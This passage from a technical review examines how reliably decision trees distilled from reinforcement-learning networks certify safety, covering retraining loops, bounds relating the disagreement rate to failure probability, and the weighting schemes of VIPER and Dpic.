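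2. Take the part of that box outside the safe region and trace it backwards through the recorded actions. This gives a counterexample region, a set of earlier states from which the tree is heading for failure.
3. Continue training the tree by reinforcement learning. Half of the runs start in counterexample regions. The other half start from the ordinary start states, so that the tree doesn't forget how to handle them.
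4. Check the new tree, and keep it only if it does at least as well in the check as the old one (for mountain car, it has to do better).

Tracing backwards matters because the tree can't learn how to catch a pole from states where the pole has already fallen. For cart-pole, König and colleagues go back ten steps. The loop automates what Bastani and colleagues did by hand when they repaired their Pong tree.

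The trees came from SYMPOL, a method that trains trees directly on reward. As a control, König and colleagues ran the same loop but started every training run from the ordinary start states.

| | Mountain car: runs of the loop that ended in a full proof | Cart-pole: average steps verified, out of 200 | Cart-pole: average return, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0 of 60 | 63.8 | 496 |
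| Control loop | 46 of 60 | at least 85.2 | 477 |
| VESPA | 53 of 60 | at least 92.7 | 423 |

The mountain-car property requires the car to reach the top of the hill within 200 steps from every start position the environment allows. For this property, the checker used zonotopes, which are more flexible shapes than boxes. At first, it could prove the property for 55.7% of the start region on average. VESPA reached a proof for the whole region in 53 of 60 runs, within five rounds of retraining. The average return also rose, from 84 to 92.

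The control loop already produced 46 proofs, so most of the improvement came from retraining and rechecking, not from the counterexamples. In 11 of the 60 pairs of runs, only VESPA ended with a proof, and in 4 only the control did. Chance could explain this difference, especially since all the runs began from six distinct policies.

The counterexamples made a clearer difference on cart-pole. After two rounds, VESPA had verified as many steps on average as the control had after ten. But no run of either loop proved a tree safe for all 200 steps. In 40 of VESPA's 48 runs, the checker ran out of memory, so the trees may be safe for more steps than it verified.

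The cart-pole return dropped from 496 to 423, which means that the pole fell or the cart left its track earlier or more often. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because the retraining runs stopped at step 200. Failures after that point did not count against the tree, and the property did not cover them. Any tree fitted to a specification may get worse at whatever the specification leaves out, whereas a copy of a good network would at least have learned from actions that work over the full 500 steps.

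### High returns and rare failures

König and colleagues also used VIPER to extract 21 cart-pole trees from networks, with leaf limits from 2 to 128. The checker could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. Since the checker can raise false alarms, they sampled 100 million start states to look for real failures, and found some for 20 of the 21 trees.

Only three of the 21 trees averaged at least 490 points over 30 runs. Two of these three also had real failures. One, a tree of depth 10, failed from just 12 of the 100 million start states. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a one in 8,000 chance of catching even one such failure.

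This is convincing evidence that a high average return does not show that a tree meets the strict property, which allows no failure from any start state. The return is more informative about the probability of failure. A failure before step 200 loses at least 300 of the 500 points, so a tree with a true average of 490 can fail that early in at most one run in 30. The depth-10 tree would easily satisfy a limit of 1%, like the one Farooq and Iqbal set for collisions between drones. An engineer who needs a much lower limit cannot rely on the return or on ordinary test runs.

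These checks don't show whether copying lost the safety property, because König and colleagues did not check the networks that the trees imitate. Those networks may also fail from some start states.

### Using the teacher only at the start

Critics of the fourth view point out that its methods need a model or a fast simulator and work only for small trees. Every closed-loop proof needs a model anyway, so the limit on size is the more serious objection. On tic-tac-toe, which has only 2,424 states, VIPER's tree did better than the one produced by two hours of optimisation. Nobody could search exhaustively for a tree as large as Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah policy.

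A teacher also makes learning easier, because it supplies an action for every state, while a reward may come long after the action that earned it. Zhu and colleagues' pendulum with a limited push is one example. This advantage is not universal, since the cart-pole trees that VESPA began with averaged 496 points out of 500 without a teacher.

Supporters reply that a teacher can be used to supply only the first tree. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) found in *SPOT* that a good starting tree can help a great deal. Their method, a faster successor to OMDT, alternates between computing the value of each state under the current tree and searching for the best tree given those values. On a model of a computer network protocol with 4,093 states, it scored −0.01 after an hour when it started from a random policy, and 0.64 when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes.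 On the tiger task, however, starting from an OMDT tree lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.65.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the idea with a copied tree. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt found no good small tree from scratch. They then took a tree with 236 tests that exactly copied an optimal policy, and let dtPaynt replace parts of it with smaller subtrees. After half an hour, the tree had 22 tests and had lost less than 1% of its performance. The teacher was a policy computed from the complete model rather than a neural network, and the aim was to make the tree smaller, not safer.

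VESPA could in principle repair a tree distilled from a network, since it doesn't depend on where the tree came from. The 21 VIPER trees would have been an obvious test, but König and colleagues report no attempt to repair them. The hand-repaired Pong tree is still the clearest example of engineers copying a network, finding a failure and correcting the copy.

An agreement rate measured before an engineer corrects the tree doesn't apply to the corrected tree. The new rate may be lower even though the tree is safer, because fixing a mistake that the network also makes causes the two to disagree.

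## How much safety a given rate of agreement guarantees

An engineer who checks the tree but installs the network infers the network's safety from its agreement with the tree. The rate at which the two policies disagree and the number of steps in a run are enough to calculate how much safety that agreement can guarantee.

### From disagreements to failures

Let H be the horizon and ε the disagreement rate (1 minus the agreement rate), averaged over all the states in the teacher's runs. Suppose both policies are deterministic, and the teacher controls one copy of the system while the student controls another. Both copies have the same start state and the same chance events, such as gusts of wind. They pass through the same states at least until the policies first choose different actions.

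If the policies never disagree during a run, then either both fail or neither does. The failure probabilities can therefore differ only because of runs that contain a disagreement:

|F(student) − F(teacher)| ≤ Pr[ the policies disagree at some step ].

The probability of at least one disagreement is no larger than the sum of the probabilities for the single steps. There are H steps, and ε is the average of these probabilities, so the sum is Hε:

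|F(student) − F(teacher)| ≤ Hε.

The bound also holds if ε is measured on the student's runs. The teacher's and student's runs pass through the same states up to and including the first disagreement, so one contains a disagreement exactly when the other does. Adding up the disagreement probabilities over the student's steps therefore gives the same formula with the student's rate. The two rates can differ widely, and an engineer who has measured both can use the smaller one.

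Hε is the average number of disagreements per run. If many runs end early, the average run length can replace H. The argument does not depend on which states are bad, so one measured disagreement rate applies to every probabilistic property of the same runs. That rate cannot establish the strict property, because even a very rare disagreement may occur at the one start state from which the student fails.

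### How much agreement a useful guarantee takes

Farooq and Iqbal state this bound without proof for their message-sending drones. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, it comes to 4.2, which is above 1 and so guarantees nothing, as they acknowledge. For runs of 200 steps, the bound guarantees nothing at any agreement rate up to 99.5%. It guarantees that the failure probabilities are within one percentage point of each other only if the policies disagree at most once in 100 runs on average, which is one decision in 20,000, or 99.995% agreement.

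With several agents, the disagreement rates add up, because the runs diverge as soon as any one student departs from its teacher. The 2.1% rate is for a single drone, whose bound is 4.2, so the bound for a team of five is 5 × 4.2 = 21. A guarantee within one percentage point would require 99.999% agreement for each drone.

Trees may be unable to reach such rates. When Farooq and Iqbal raised the maximum depth from 15 to 20, the number of leaves per tree grew from about 1,800 to 4,200, but agreement rose only from 97.9% to 98.3%. A theorem in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) suggests why progress is so slow. Suppose the network's action changes along a slanted boundary, and the student cuts the range of each of d features into equal slices. Keeping disagreement below ε requires slices so thin that the boundary crosses a number of cells proportional to (1/ε)^(d−1).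 Cart-pole has four features, so for ε = 0.00005 this number is 20,000³, or 8 trillion, times a constant. The theorem assumes that states are spread evenly. Real runs concentrate in a small part of the state space, and a tree can place its thresholds there, so the practical requirement may be far lower.

Confirming an agreement rate of 99.995% also takes a lot of data. Even if the policies never disagree in the sample, 95% confidence requires about 60,000 independent states, three times as many as the drone study held out. States from the same run resemble each other, so even more are needed if the sample includes many from each run.

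### A student that fails despite 99.9% agreement

The agreement rate alone does not allow a much stronger bound, even though this one may look weak. Suppose a car drives for 200 steps, with a 0.1% chance at each step that an obstacle appears in its lane. The teacher always brakes in time and never crashes. The student drives exactly like the teacher except that it does not brake for obstacles, so it crashes whenever one appears.

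On the teacher's runs, the two policies agree in 99.9% of states. The student completes a run without a crash with probability 0.999^200 ≈ 0.82, so it fails in about 18% of runs. The bound is slightly higher, at 20%, because some of the teacher's runs contain two or more obstacles and the sum includes each of them. The student's runs end at the first obstacle, so they never contain more than one disagreement. If the agreement rate is measured on those runs, the bound equals the failure probability exactly.

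A different student with the same 99.9% agreement might differ from the teacher only in which of two empty lanes it uses, and never crash. An engineer who knows only the agreement rate cannot tell these students apart. The bound is right for that engineer, though it is often far too pessimistic, as it was for the drones, whose collision probabilities differed by only 0.1 points.

### Bounds on lost reward

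Most results on imitation bound how much reward the student loses. Reward is harder to protect than safety in one respect, because a failure counts only once per run, while the student may lose reward at every step after its run separates from the network's. With one point per step, a single disagreement can lose the student up to T points in a run of T steps. There are Tε disagreements per run on average, so the average loss can reach T²ε, and this quadratic growth makes behavioural cloning risky.

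Three published bounds handle this problem differently. The table leaves out a smaller extra term in the bounds for DAgger and Q-DAgger, the version of DAgger that VIPER is based on.

| Bound on lost reward | States on which ε is measured | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger: uTε | Those visited by the students from all training rounds | One wrong action costs at most u; convex loss; many rounds |
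| Q-DAgger: Tε, with each disagreement weighted by its possible cost | The same | The teacher can estimate future reward; convex loss; many rounds |
| Discounted: 2Rε / (1 − γ)² | Those visited by the teacher, with early steps counting more | No single reward exceeds R in size |

The DAgger bound comes from Ross and colleagues, and Bastani and colleagues restate it for comparison with their own. The term u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over afterwards. The student's later mistakes count separately. If the teacher can recover from any single mistake, u is small and the bound is good. In cart-pole, a wrong push at a bad moment may drop the pole and lose all remaining reward, which makes u close to T and the bound quadratic in T again.

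The same reasoning can give a tighter bound on failures. If a failed run counts as a loss of 1 and any other run as 0, then u is the most by which one wrong action can raise the teacher's failure probability, and the student's failure probability exceeds the teacher's by at most uHε. If the average of 4.2 disagreements held on a tree's own runs, and no single wrong move raised the network's failure probability by more than 0.1 percentage points, the tree's failure probability would be at most 0.42 points higher than the network's. That would be a useful guarantee, but establishing the 0.1-point limit requires knowing how well the network recovers from a wrong move in every state where the policies disagree.

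Bastani and colleagues include the severity of mistakes in ε. Q-DAgger, like VIPER, weights each disagreement by how much reward the worst action in that state would lose. To show why the weights are needed, they describe an agent in the middle of a row of states. With 99 states on each side, the teacher walks left for 98 steps and then turns down to a prize of 300 points. A prize of slightly more than 299 points lies at the right end. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher in 99 of the 100 states it visits, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A student that always walks right agrees in only one of 100 states and earns almost the maximum.

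The theorem for Q-DAgger requires a convex, bowl-shaped loss, which VIPER's trees lack. It also requires more than a billion rounds of training for 200 steps and weights of up to 200 points, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. VIPER used 80 rounds for Atari Pong. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge the lack of convexity, but later papers sometimes overlook it. Garrido-Merchán credits VIPER with a proven bound for its trees, and Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues write in *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers* that VIPER inherits DAgger's bounds.

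The missing theorem matters less once a tree exists, because an engineer can then run the tree, count how often it disagrees with the teacher, and apply the bound Hε, which holds for any tree however it was trained. The theorems for DAgger and Q-DAgger differ in that they guarantee, before training starts, that it will produce a good student.

### Exact disagreement in a small world

The discounted bound comes from Garrido-Merchán, whose student policies are Prolog programs, made up of logical rules. Each policy is an ordered list of rules, and the first rule whose condition holds determines the action. In one list, the first rule is to follow the path to the goal if one is open, and the second is to pick up the key if the agent is standing on it. The bounds above apply to these lists as well as to trees.

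The main test is a grid with two rooms, where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It earns 1 point at the goal and loses 0.01 points per step. Only 16,944 states are reachable, so Garrido-Merchán could query the network in all of them. Solving a system of linear equations then gave each policy's exact return and the exact rate of disagreement.

A further stage edits the rules, keeping a change only if the exact return rises. The table shows typical values for 15 fully trained networks and 15 whose training stopped early. The gap is the difference in return between the program and a version of the network that always takes its most probable action.

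| Networks and programs | Disagreement | Discounted bound | Refined bound | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained networks | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Training stopped early | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| Training stopped early, program edited | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.99, the discounted bound is 19,800 times ε. Every policy's return lies between −99 and 99, so the bound rules nothing out unless the policies disagree in less than 1% of states. The best possible return on this task is only 0.812, so a bound of 994 is far too loose to be useful. A corresponding bound for discounted failure probabilities is tighter because a failure counts only once. It is ε / (1 − γ), or 100 times ε, but at 5% disagreement it is still 5, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

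The refined bound weights each disagreement by its effect, which is the difference between the student's return and the return it would get if it took the teacher's action once and then continued by its own rules. For the fully trained networks, this bound is typically about 13,700 times smaller than the discounted bound and equals the actual gap. The bound matches the gap because no disagreement left the student worse off, so nothing cancelled out in the sum.

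The refined bound has limited practical use because it requires a complete model and the student's exact return from every state. Anyone who has these can compute the teacher's and the student's returns directly. The bound is more useful for identifying which disagreements account for a known gap.

The agreement rate may also be a poor measure of a program's quality. Editing the programs raised disagreement from 29.2% to 31.5%, yet 14 of the 15 edited programs achieved the best possible return, and the other came very close.

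### Agreement measured only on the teacher's runs

Researchers often measure agreement on held-out states from the teacher's runs because that data is already available. The bound Hε is valid for this rate, but it is useful only when it is small. At typical rates of agreement, the student soon departs from the teacher's runs, and the measured rate does not apply to the states it reaches afterwards.

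A student can agree more often with its teacher on the teacher's runs without becoming any safer. Garrido-Merchán observed this with a simulated moon lander. Rule lists trained by behavioural cloning agreed more often with the network on held-out states when their thresholds were finer, but they crashed at every level of detail. Their average returns were between −467 and −240, while the network averaged 221. Lists trained with DAgger improved steadily and reached 155. Even the most detailed lists agreed with the network in only about 78% of states, so the experiment doesn't show that a student can fail despite near-perfect agreement.

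The effect depends on the task. On the two-link acrobot, cloning and DAgger did about equally well, probably because the student can make up for a bad push on the next swing.

A much larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 students, including trees, linear policies and small networks. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, students trained with DAgger earned more reward than those trained by cloning. DAgger's rounds shared a fixed budget of samples, so its advantage does not come simply from collecting more data. Kohler and colleagues think the probable reason is that cloning trains students on a narrower range of states. They measured reward, not agreement or failures, so their results do not show how much agreement on the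 teacher's runs overstates safety.

An agreement rate can also become irrelevant when the task changes. Garrido-Merchán trained students on an 8 × 8 grid with a key and a door, then tested them on other sizes. Trees that used absolute positions, such as the agent's column, earned no reward on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids. Trees that used relations, such as the direction of the path to the key, did about as well as the network on all three sizes. On the original grid, these relational trees agreed with the network in about 98.7% of held-out states, while a Prolog list agreed with it in only 90.7%. On the largest grid, however, the list earned slightly more reward than the relational trees.

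The agreement rate in the bound must also be a plain average over all the steps of a run. This excludes rates from filtered samples, such as the one Dmitruka and Freivalds measured only on heavily loaded states of their power grid, and rates from VIPER's training set, in which important states are deliberately overrepresented.

### When the deployed teacher acts at random

Many networks assign a probability to each action and then choose an action at random according to those probabilities. Researchers often train the student to choose the most probable action and then count how often it does so. A student can score 100% on this measure and still behave very differently from the network, which sometimes chooses other actions.

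In Garrido-Merchán's comparisons, for example, the networks whose training stopped early in the two-room grid earned about 0.71 on average when they drew their actions at random, but only about 0.24 when they always took the most probable one. A perfect copy of the most probable actions would also have earned about 0.24. The gap probably arose because an agent that always does the same thing in the same place can get stuck in a loop, which a random choice would eventually break. For the fully trained networks the gap was much smaller, about 0.77 against 0.74.

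Randomness can also do harm, and may have done so in the power-grid network, which did not last as long as the tree copied from it. Garrido-Merchán therefore treats the difference between the network sampling its actions and the network always taking its most probable action as a separate quantity, which can be positive or negative, and adds it to the discounted bound.

In the bound Hε, ε should be the probability that the network's randomly drawn action differs from the student's. Suppose that a network gives its preferred action a probability of 90% in every state. A student that always chooses that action still disagrees with the network in 10% of steps, so over 200 steps Hε is 20. Engineers can avoid this by switching off the random draw when they install the network, but they then have to test it in that mode, because earlier test results may no longer apply.

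### How long the two policies stay together

The rate of agreement on single states also doesn't measure how disagreements are spread across runs. Suppose a tree disagrees with its network in 2,000 of the 200,000 decisions in 1,000 runs, so that agreement is 99% and Hε is 2. If all 2,000 disagreements fall in the same ten runs, the policies make the same decisions throughout the other 990, and their failure probabilities can differ by at most one percentage point. If every run contains two disagreements, the policies diverge in every run, and there is no guarantee on how much their failure probabilities differ.

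Abdelzad and colleagues propose directly measuring how long two policies act the same. Their metric, non-divergent path length, is the number of steps in one policy's recorded run before the other would first have chosen a different action. Later matches do not count, because by then the two policies would be in different states.

They prove that for two deterministic policies, this length has the same average whether the teacher or the student generates the runs. Their proof also shows that the same is true of the probability that the two policies agree at every step up to a given point. The rate of agreement on single states, however, can depend on which policy generates the runs.

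The share of runs without any disagreement is more useful for a guarantee than the average number of steps before the first disagreement. An average of 190 steps out of 200 could mean that the tree and the network disagree at the first step in 5% of runs and never in the rest, or that they first disagree near the end of every run. Their failure probabilities differ by at most the share of runs with a disagreement, which is never larger than Hε.

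When a proof covers only the first few steps of a run, only agreement during those steps matters. Suppose a tree is proven safe for ten steps, like the cart-pole tree of Bastani and colleagues. If it chose the same actions as its network throughout those steps in 99.9% of runs, the network could fail within them in at most 0.1% of runs.

DAgger and VIPER are poor at making the tree agree with the network early in a run. In cart-pole trials by Abdelzad and colleagues, trees from both methods disagreed with the network much more often than cloned trees trained on the same total amount of data, and the disagreement peaked before step 20. Cloning did even better when training used only the first 40 steps of each run. This is consistent with the finding that DAgger students earn more reward, because practice at recovering from mistakes helps a student that has to control the system alone. But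 an engineer who wants to learn about the network from the tree needs the tree to be accurate before the first mistake.

Abdelzad and colleagues designed a training method to keep the tree in agreement with the network for longer. Each round adds 25 new runs of the network, then cuts every run at the first state where the latest tree disagrees with the network. A new tree is trained on the parts that remain, including the states where the disagreements occurred. In 50 repetitions each on cart-pole, mountain car and Atari Pong, these trees agreed with the network for longer on average than cloned trees trained on the same number of states.

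The difference was largest on Pong, where a game lasts about 1,600 steps and cloned trees diverged from the network almost immediately. The network takes images as input, while the trees receive only seven numbers computed from those images. Two situations with different images may therefore give a tree the same input, in which case no tree can match the network everywhere. VIPER's tree still achieved a perfect score with the same seven numbers. Abdelzad and colleagues report no safety proofs for their trees.

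An engineer can estimate the share of runs in which the tree and the network agree throughout without giving the network control. This share is the same whichever policy is in control, so the verified tree can run the system while a computer records what the network would have done in each state. If about 300 complete runs pass without a disagreement, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the policies disagree in at most 1% of runs. If the tree is proven safe for the whole horizon, the network's failure probability is then also at most 1%. But at the drones' rate of 4.2 disagreements per run, even one run without a disagreement may be rare.

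## Which disagreements make the student safer or less safe

The bound Hε treats every disagreement as a possible failure and does not indicate which policy is safer. A disagreement may cause a failure, prevent one or make no difference. An exact formula for the gap between the two failure probabilities accounts for all three.

### An exact formula for the difference in safety

Suppose that a run ends as soon as it reaches a bad state. Let F_t(s) be the probability that the teacher fails before the horizon if it takes control in state s at step t. Let F_t(s, a) be the same probability if the system first takes action a and the teacher controls every later step. Then

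F(student) − F(teacher) = Σ E[ F_t(s_t, student(s_t)) − F_t(s_t) ], summed over t = 0, …, H − 1,

where s_t is the state the student meets at step t of its own run, and E is the average over runs.

Bastani and colleagues prove this identity for lost reward, and it applies to safety if a run loses one point for reaching a bad state and all other rewards are zero. To see why it holds, suppose the student controls the first t steps of a run and then hands over to the teacher. A handover at step 0 gives the teacher's failure probability, and a handover at step H gives the student's. Delaying the handover by one step changes only who acts at that step, so the failure probability changes by one term of the sum. Adding these changes from step 0 to step H gives the difference between the student's and the teacher's failure probabilities.

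The term is zero when the teacher is deterministic and the student chooses the same action. It is positive if a disagreement is harmful and negative if it is helpful. Each term is at most 1 in size, so assuming that every disagreement does the maximum harm gives the bound Hε again.

If the teacher samples its actions, F_t(s) is an average over all the actions it might take, so the term may be nonzero even when the student takes the teacher's most probable action.

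### Three students with 98% agreement

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 50 decisions on its route, and only one of them, at a blind crossing, affects whether it hits someone. When the network controls the robot, it slows down there and hits someone in 4% of runs. Stopping first would reduce this to 1%, and crossing at full speed would raise it to 30%.

Three trees each disagree with the network at one of the 50 decisions in a run, so all three have 98% agreement. The bound Hε is 50 × 0.02 = 1 for each tree, which guarantees nothing. The table applies a 2% limit to the collision probability. Its last column shows the results for a better network that fails at the crossing in only 0.5% of runs, with the trees' choices unchanged.

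| The tree's one disagreement | Change from the 4% network | Tree's failure probability | Outcome with the 4% network | Outcome with the 0.5% network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the other side of an empty aisle | 0 | 4% | Both fail | Inherited (tree fails in 0.5%) |
| Stops at the crossing | −3 points | 1% | Reversed | Inherited (tree fails in 1%) |
| Crosses at full speed | +26 points | 30% | Both fail | Lost |

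Stopping makes the tree safer than the 4% network but less safe than the 0.5% network. Whether a disagreement makes the tree safer therefore depends on how good the network's action was, as well as the tree's.

Only 7% of the drone trees' disagreements occurred close to another drone, but that figure isn't enough to judge their effect on safety, which depends on how much each one raised or lowered the chance of a collision.

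### When disagreements can only do harm

If the teacher already takes the safest possible action in every state, no disagreement can make the student safer. But a student may still be safer than a teacher that earns the highest possible reward, because the safest action is not always the one that earns the most.

This case would be very useful to engineers who check a tree but install the network. If disagreements could only raise the tree's failure probability, the network would be at least as safe as the tree, and any limit proven for the tree would hold for the network however often the two disagree. Farooq and Iqbal mention tighter bounds for this case as future work. However, engineers would first have to show that the network always takes the safest action, which is harder than showing that it meets a limit.

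Disagreements can also interact. Suppose a network steers a car left of an obstacle and a tree steers it right, and both always get past. If the network took over just after the tree had turned right, it would swing back left and hit the obstacle half the time. The tree's first turn therefore adds 50 percentage points to the sum. At the next step, the tree keeps right where the network would swing back, which subtracts the same 50 points.

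The total of zero is correct, but neither disagreement is harmless by itself. If an engineer removed only the second one by making the tree follow the network there, half of all runs would crash.

### How agreement can favour the worse student

In Bastani and colleagues' row of states, the student that always walks left nearly always agrees with its teacher but earns nothing. The formula, applied to reward, assigns all 300 lost points to the student's one mistake, which it makes where the teacher turns down to the prize, because the row ends one step further on. The student that always walks right earns almost the maximum, even though it nearly always disagrees with the teacher. Its first 98 disagreements lose no points, because after any one of them the teacher would still have time to walk back and collect its prize. Only the last step, onto the slightly smaller prize, reduces the reward,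 by less than one point.

Their theorem extends the example to rows of any length. As the horizon T grows, the left-walking student's disagreement rate shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but its average loss per step does not. The right-walking student's disagreement rate stays high, while its average loss per step shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

The same happens with safety. If leaving the row at the left end counts as a crash and reaching either prize counts as safe, the left-walking student always crashes and the right-walking one never does.

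The example allows only these two students, but a tree with a few threshold tests on the agent's position could copy the teacher exactly, and then the agreement rate would not be misleading. The problem arises when the student is too simple to copy the teacher exactly and the training method has to choose which mistakes to accept.

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a related example with policies that choose actions at random. On certain two-step runs, a bad student gives every action the same probability as the teacher does, while a good student gives one action a slightly different probability. If the sample contains only runs of these kinds, any loss that increases with distance from the teacher is at least as low for the bad student as for the good one. Weighting some runs more heavily or capping large differences does not change this. A training method that replaces its current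 student only when another has a lower loss will therefore not switch from the bad student to the good one.

Agreement can also be a poor guide in less artificial cases. Dmitruka and Freivalds found that their random forest agreed with the neural network less often than their single tree did, but both kept the power grid running equally long.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

VIPER weights each state by how bad the worst action there would be, which is meant to prevent mistakes like the left-walking student's. If the robot's weights were based on collisions, the crossing would have a weight of 26 percentage points and every other state a weight of zero, so training would use the tree's tests to get the crossing right.

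In Atari Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, Bastani and colleagues compared how small a tree could be and still reach a given score, with and without these weights.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

They think the likely reason is that VIPER's trees are more accurate in critical states. This is plausible, because the weights are the main difference between the two methods.

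However, the weights depend on the worst action in a state, not on the action the tree takes. At the crossing, VIPER would therefore treat stopping and driving at full speed as equally serious mistakes, although stopping makes the robot safer and driving at full speed causes a collision in 30% of runs.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, propose a method called Dpic. For each state in the data, it scores every action by how much the system would lose by taking that action once and then following the teacher. Each leaf gets the action with the lowest total loss over its states.

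Suppose a leaf covers ten states. The teacher slows down in six of them and stops in the other four. Where it slows down, stopping instead would lose 1 point and going at full speed would lose 26. Where it stops, slowing down instead would lose 10 points and going at full speed would lose 30.

- **VIPER:** slowing down has a total weight of 6 × 26 = 156 and stopping has 4 × 30 = 120, so the leaf slows down.
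- **Dpic:** slowing down everywhere would cost 4 × 10 = 40 points and stopping everywhere would cost 6 × 1 = 6, so the leaf stops.

Dpic's choice is better if the costs are right. But Li and colleagues calculate them on states from the teacher's runs, while the exact formula requires states from the student's. A small tree soon reaches states outside the teacher's runs, and the costs then no longer add up to its true loss. On cart-pole, trees with at most seven nodes averaged 112.5 points out of 200 when trained on costs alone, compared with 167.8 for behavioural cloning.

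Adding a small penalty for every disagreement raised the average to 194.0. So agreement still helps, probably because it keeps the student near the states for which the costs were calculated. But with up to 31 nodes, the trees trained on costs alone did best, at 199.2.

Li and colleagues' best variant beat all the other methods in 15 of 18 combinations of task and tree size. The comparison favors their method, because they tried four variants of it and chose the penalty size by the resulting reward.

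Their results on Atari Pong show that a student can visit much the same states as its teacher and still perform badly. They limited trees to 80 nodes and measured how far each student's visited states differed from the teacher's. A version of VIPER trained only on the teacher's runs matched the teacher's states about as closely as Dpic did, but it averaged −7.6 points, while standard VIPER averaged 21.0.

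### Why the teacher's estimates cannot reveal its mistakes

VIPER and Dpic both rely on the teacher's own estimates of future reward, which cannot show when a disagreement is helpful. A deep Q-network always takes the action with the highest estimate, so every other action looks no better. For networks without such estimates, both methods use the network's action probabilities, so the most probable action always looks best. If the network is wrong about the crossing, its estimates are wrong there too, and the tree learns to copy the mistake.

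A student can still do better than its teacher. On acrobot, Li and colleagues report an average of −102.0 for the teacher and averages between −82 and −94 for their cloned trees. If they measured both the same way, the trees' disagreements must have helped on average. Cloning does not use estimates of future reward, so the improvement must have another cause, such as the tree's simplicity.

### When reward and safety differ

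VIPER's weights protect safety only to the extent that the reward penalises failure. In Atari Pong, the reward depends only on points won and lost, so the weights reflect nothing else. Suppose the warehouse robot earns points for arriving on time and loses none for hitting people. If all its actions at the crossing lead to the same arrival time, the crossing has a weight of zero and would never appear in VIPER's training set.

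The tree would still assign an action to the crossing, but the other states in the same leaf would determine that action. Something similar may happen even with states that appear in the data. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest their tree briefly overloaded a line because it did not distinguish finely enough between similar states.

A small penalty may not be enough either. If the weights were based on the drone networks' reward, a state where a wrong move causes a collision, which carries a one-point penalty, would count far less than a state where a wrong move loses the team its 100 points for capturing all the targets. Even a reward that depends directly on failure can hide rare failures. For example, König and colleagues found that near-perfect cart-pole trees failed from a few start states.

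The obvious remedy is to base the weights on the probability of failure. In the notation of the formula, the weight of a state would be

max over a of F_t(s, a) − F_t(s),

the most that one wrong action could add to the teacher's failure probability. This requires estimates of failure in addition to those of reward.

Researchers already train such estimates for other purposes. *SCPO* (2023) defines a function for the probability that the system stays safe forever if it takes an action and then follows the policy. One minus this is the failure probability F_t(s, a) without a time limit. *Safety Modulation* (2025) trains a similar function, called a safety critic, alongside the usual estimate of reward. It predicts the total penalty for future violations, giving later ones less weight, so a run with several violations counts for more than a run with one.

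Both methods train a policy directly and do not distil trees. Combining them with VIPER seems straightforward, and a separate estimate of failure could also reveal disagreements that make the student safer. But a good network seldom fails, so an estimate trained on its runs would have few failures to learn from, especially in the unusual states where a tree is most likely to go wrong.

### Many small disagreements

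Small disagreements can make a tree less safe even when no single state is critical. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) describes a tree that differs only slightly from its network at each step, but the differences add up.

The network balances a pole by pushing a cart with any force between −3 and 3. It scored the maximum of 1,000 points in every evaluation run. The student is a tree of depth at most 7 with a fixed force in each leaf. Al-Tamari and Kadour gave it an extra feature, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, so that one threshold test could use both. They also added noise to the network's actions while collecting data, so the tree could learn how the network recovers from near-failures.

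With continuous forces, the two policies rarely choose exactly the same action, so the researchers compared the size of the forces. On the same recorded states, the tree's forces closely followed the network's, though they changed in jumps. The tree also kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs.

When the tree controlled the cart, however, it kept switching between pushing left and right, and the pole swung back and forth between two angles. The network applies a smooth force and holds the pole almost still. A leaf with a fixed force cannot reduce its push gradually as the pole approaches upright, so it pushes too far and another leaf has to push back. The linear leaves in Bastani and colleagues' stable cart-pole tree avoid this problem.

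Whether this makes the tree less safe depends on the safety property. If the property only forbids a fallen pole, both policies satisfied it in the tests. But Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that the rapid switching could cause severe wear on a real machine. If the property limits how often the force may change direction, the network may satisfy it while the tree violates it.

The exact formula can count these switches if each change of direction carries a one-point penalty and the state includes the previous force. Each term is then small, because the network would quickly steady the system if it took over after a single switch. The total is large only because the tree keeps switching. VIPER would give these states little weight for survival, since no single push there would drop the pole.

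The paper puts the swing at about ±0.5 radians, which cannot be right because a run ends as soon as the pole leans more than about 0.209 radians. Al-Tamari and Kadour also describe their results as mathematical proof that the pole stays within its limits, but fifty successful runs are compatible with a failure probability of up to about 6%. They suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter. This might reduce the wear, but it would also delay the tree's reactions, so the filtered tree would need a new safety check.

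### Safe teachers and unfamiliar tasks

A student may agree closely with its teacher on the tasks it was trained for but much less on new ones. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this gap is larger when the teacher behaves safely.

The researchers trained three networks to fly a simulated quadcopter to a given target. One ignored safety, one avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and one learned to cope with gusts with a force of up to a fifth of the drone's weight. Student networks then imitated each of these teachers on 30 targets. The researchers kept only students whose training error fell below the same very low threshold, and tested them on ten new targets.

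On new flights to familiar targets, the students' commands typically differed from their teachers' by less than 1%. On new targets, the typical difference was about 5% for students of the unsafe teacher, 12% for students of the teacher that avoids cubes, and 14% for students of the teacher that copes with gusts.

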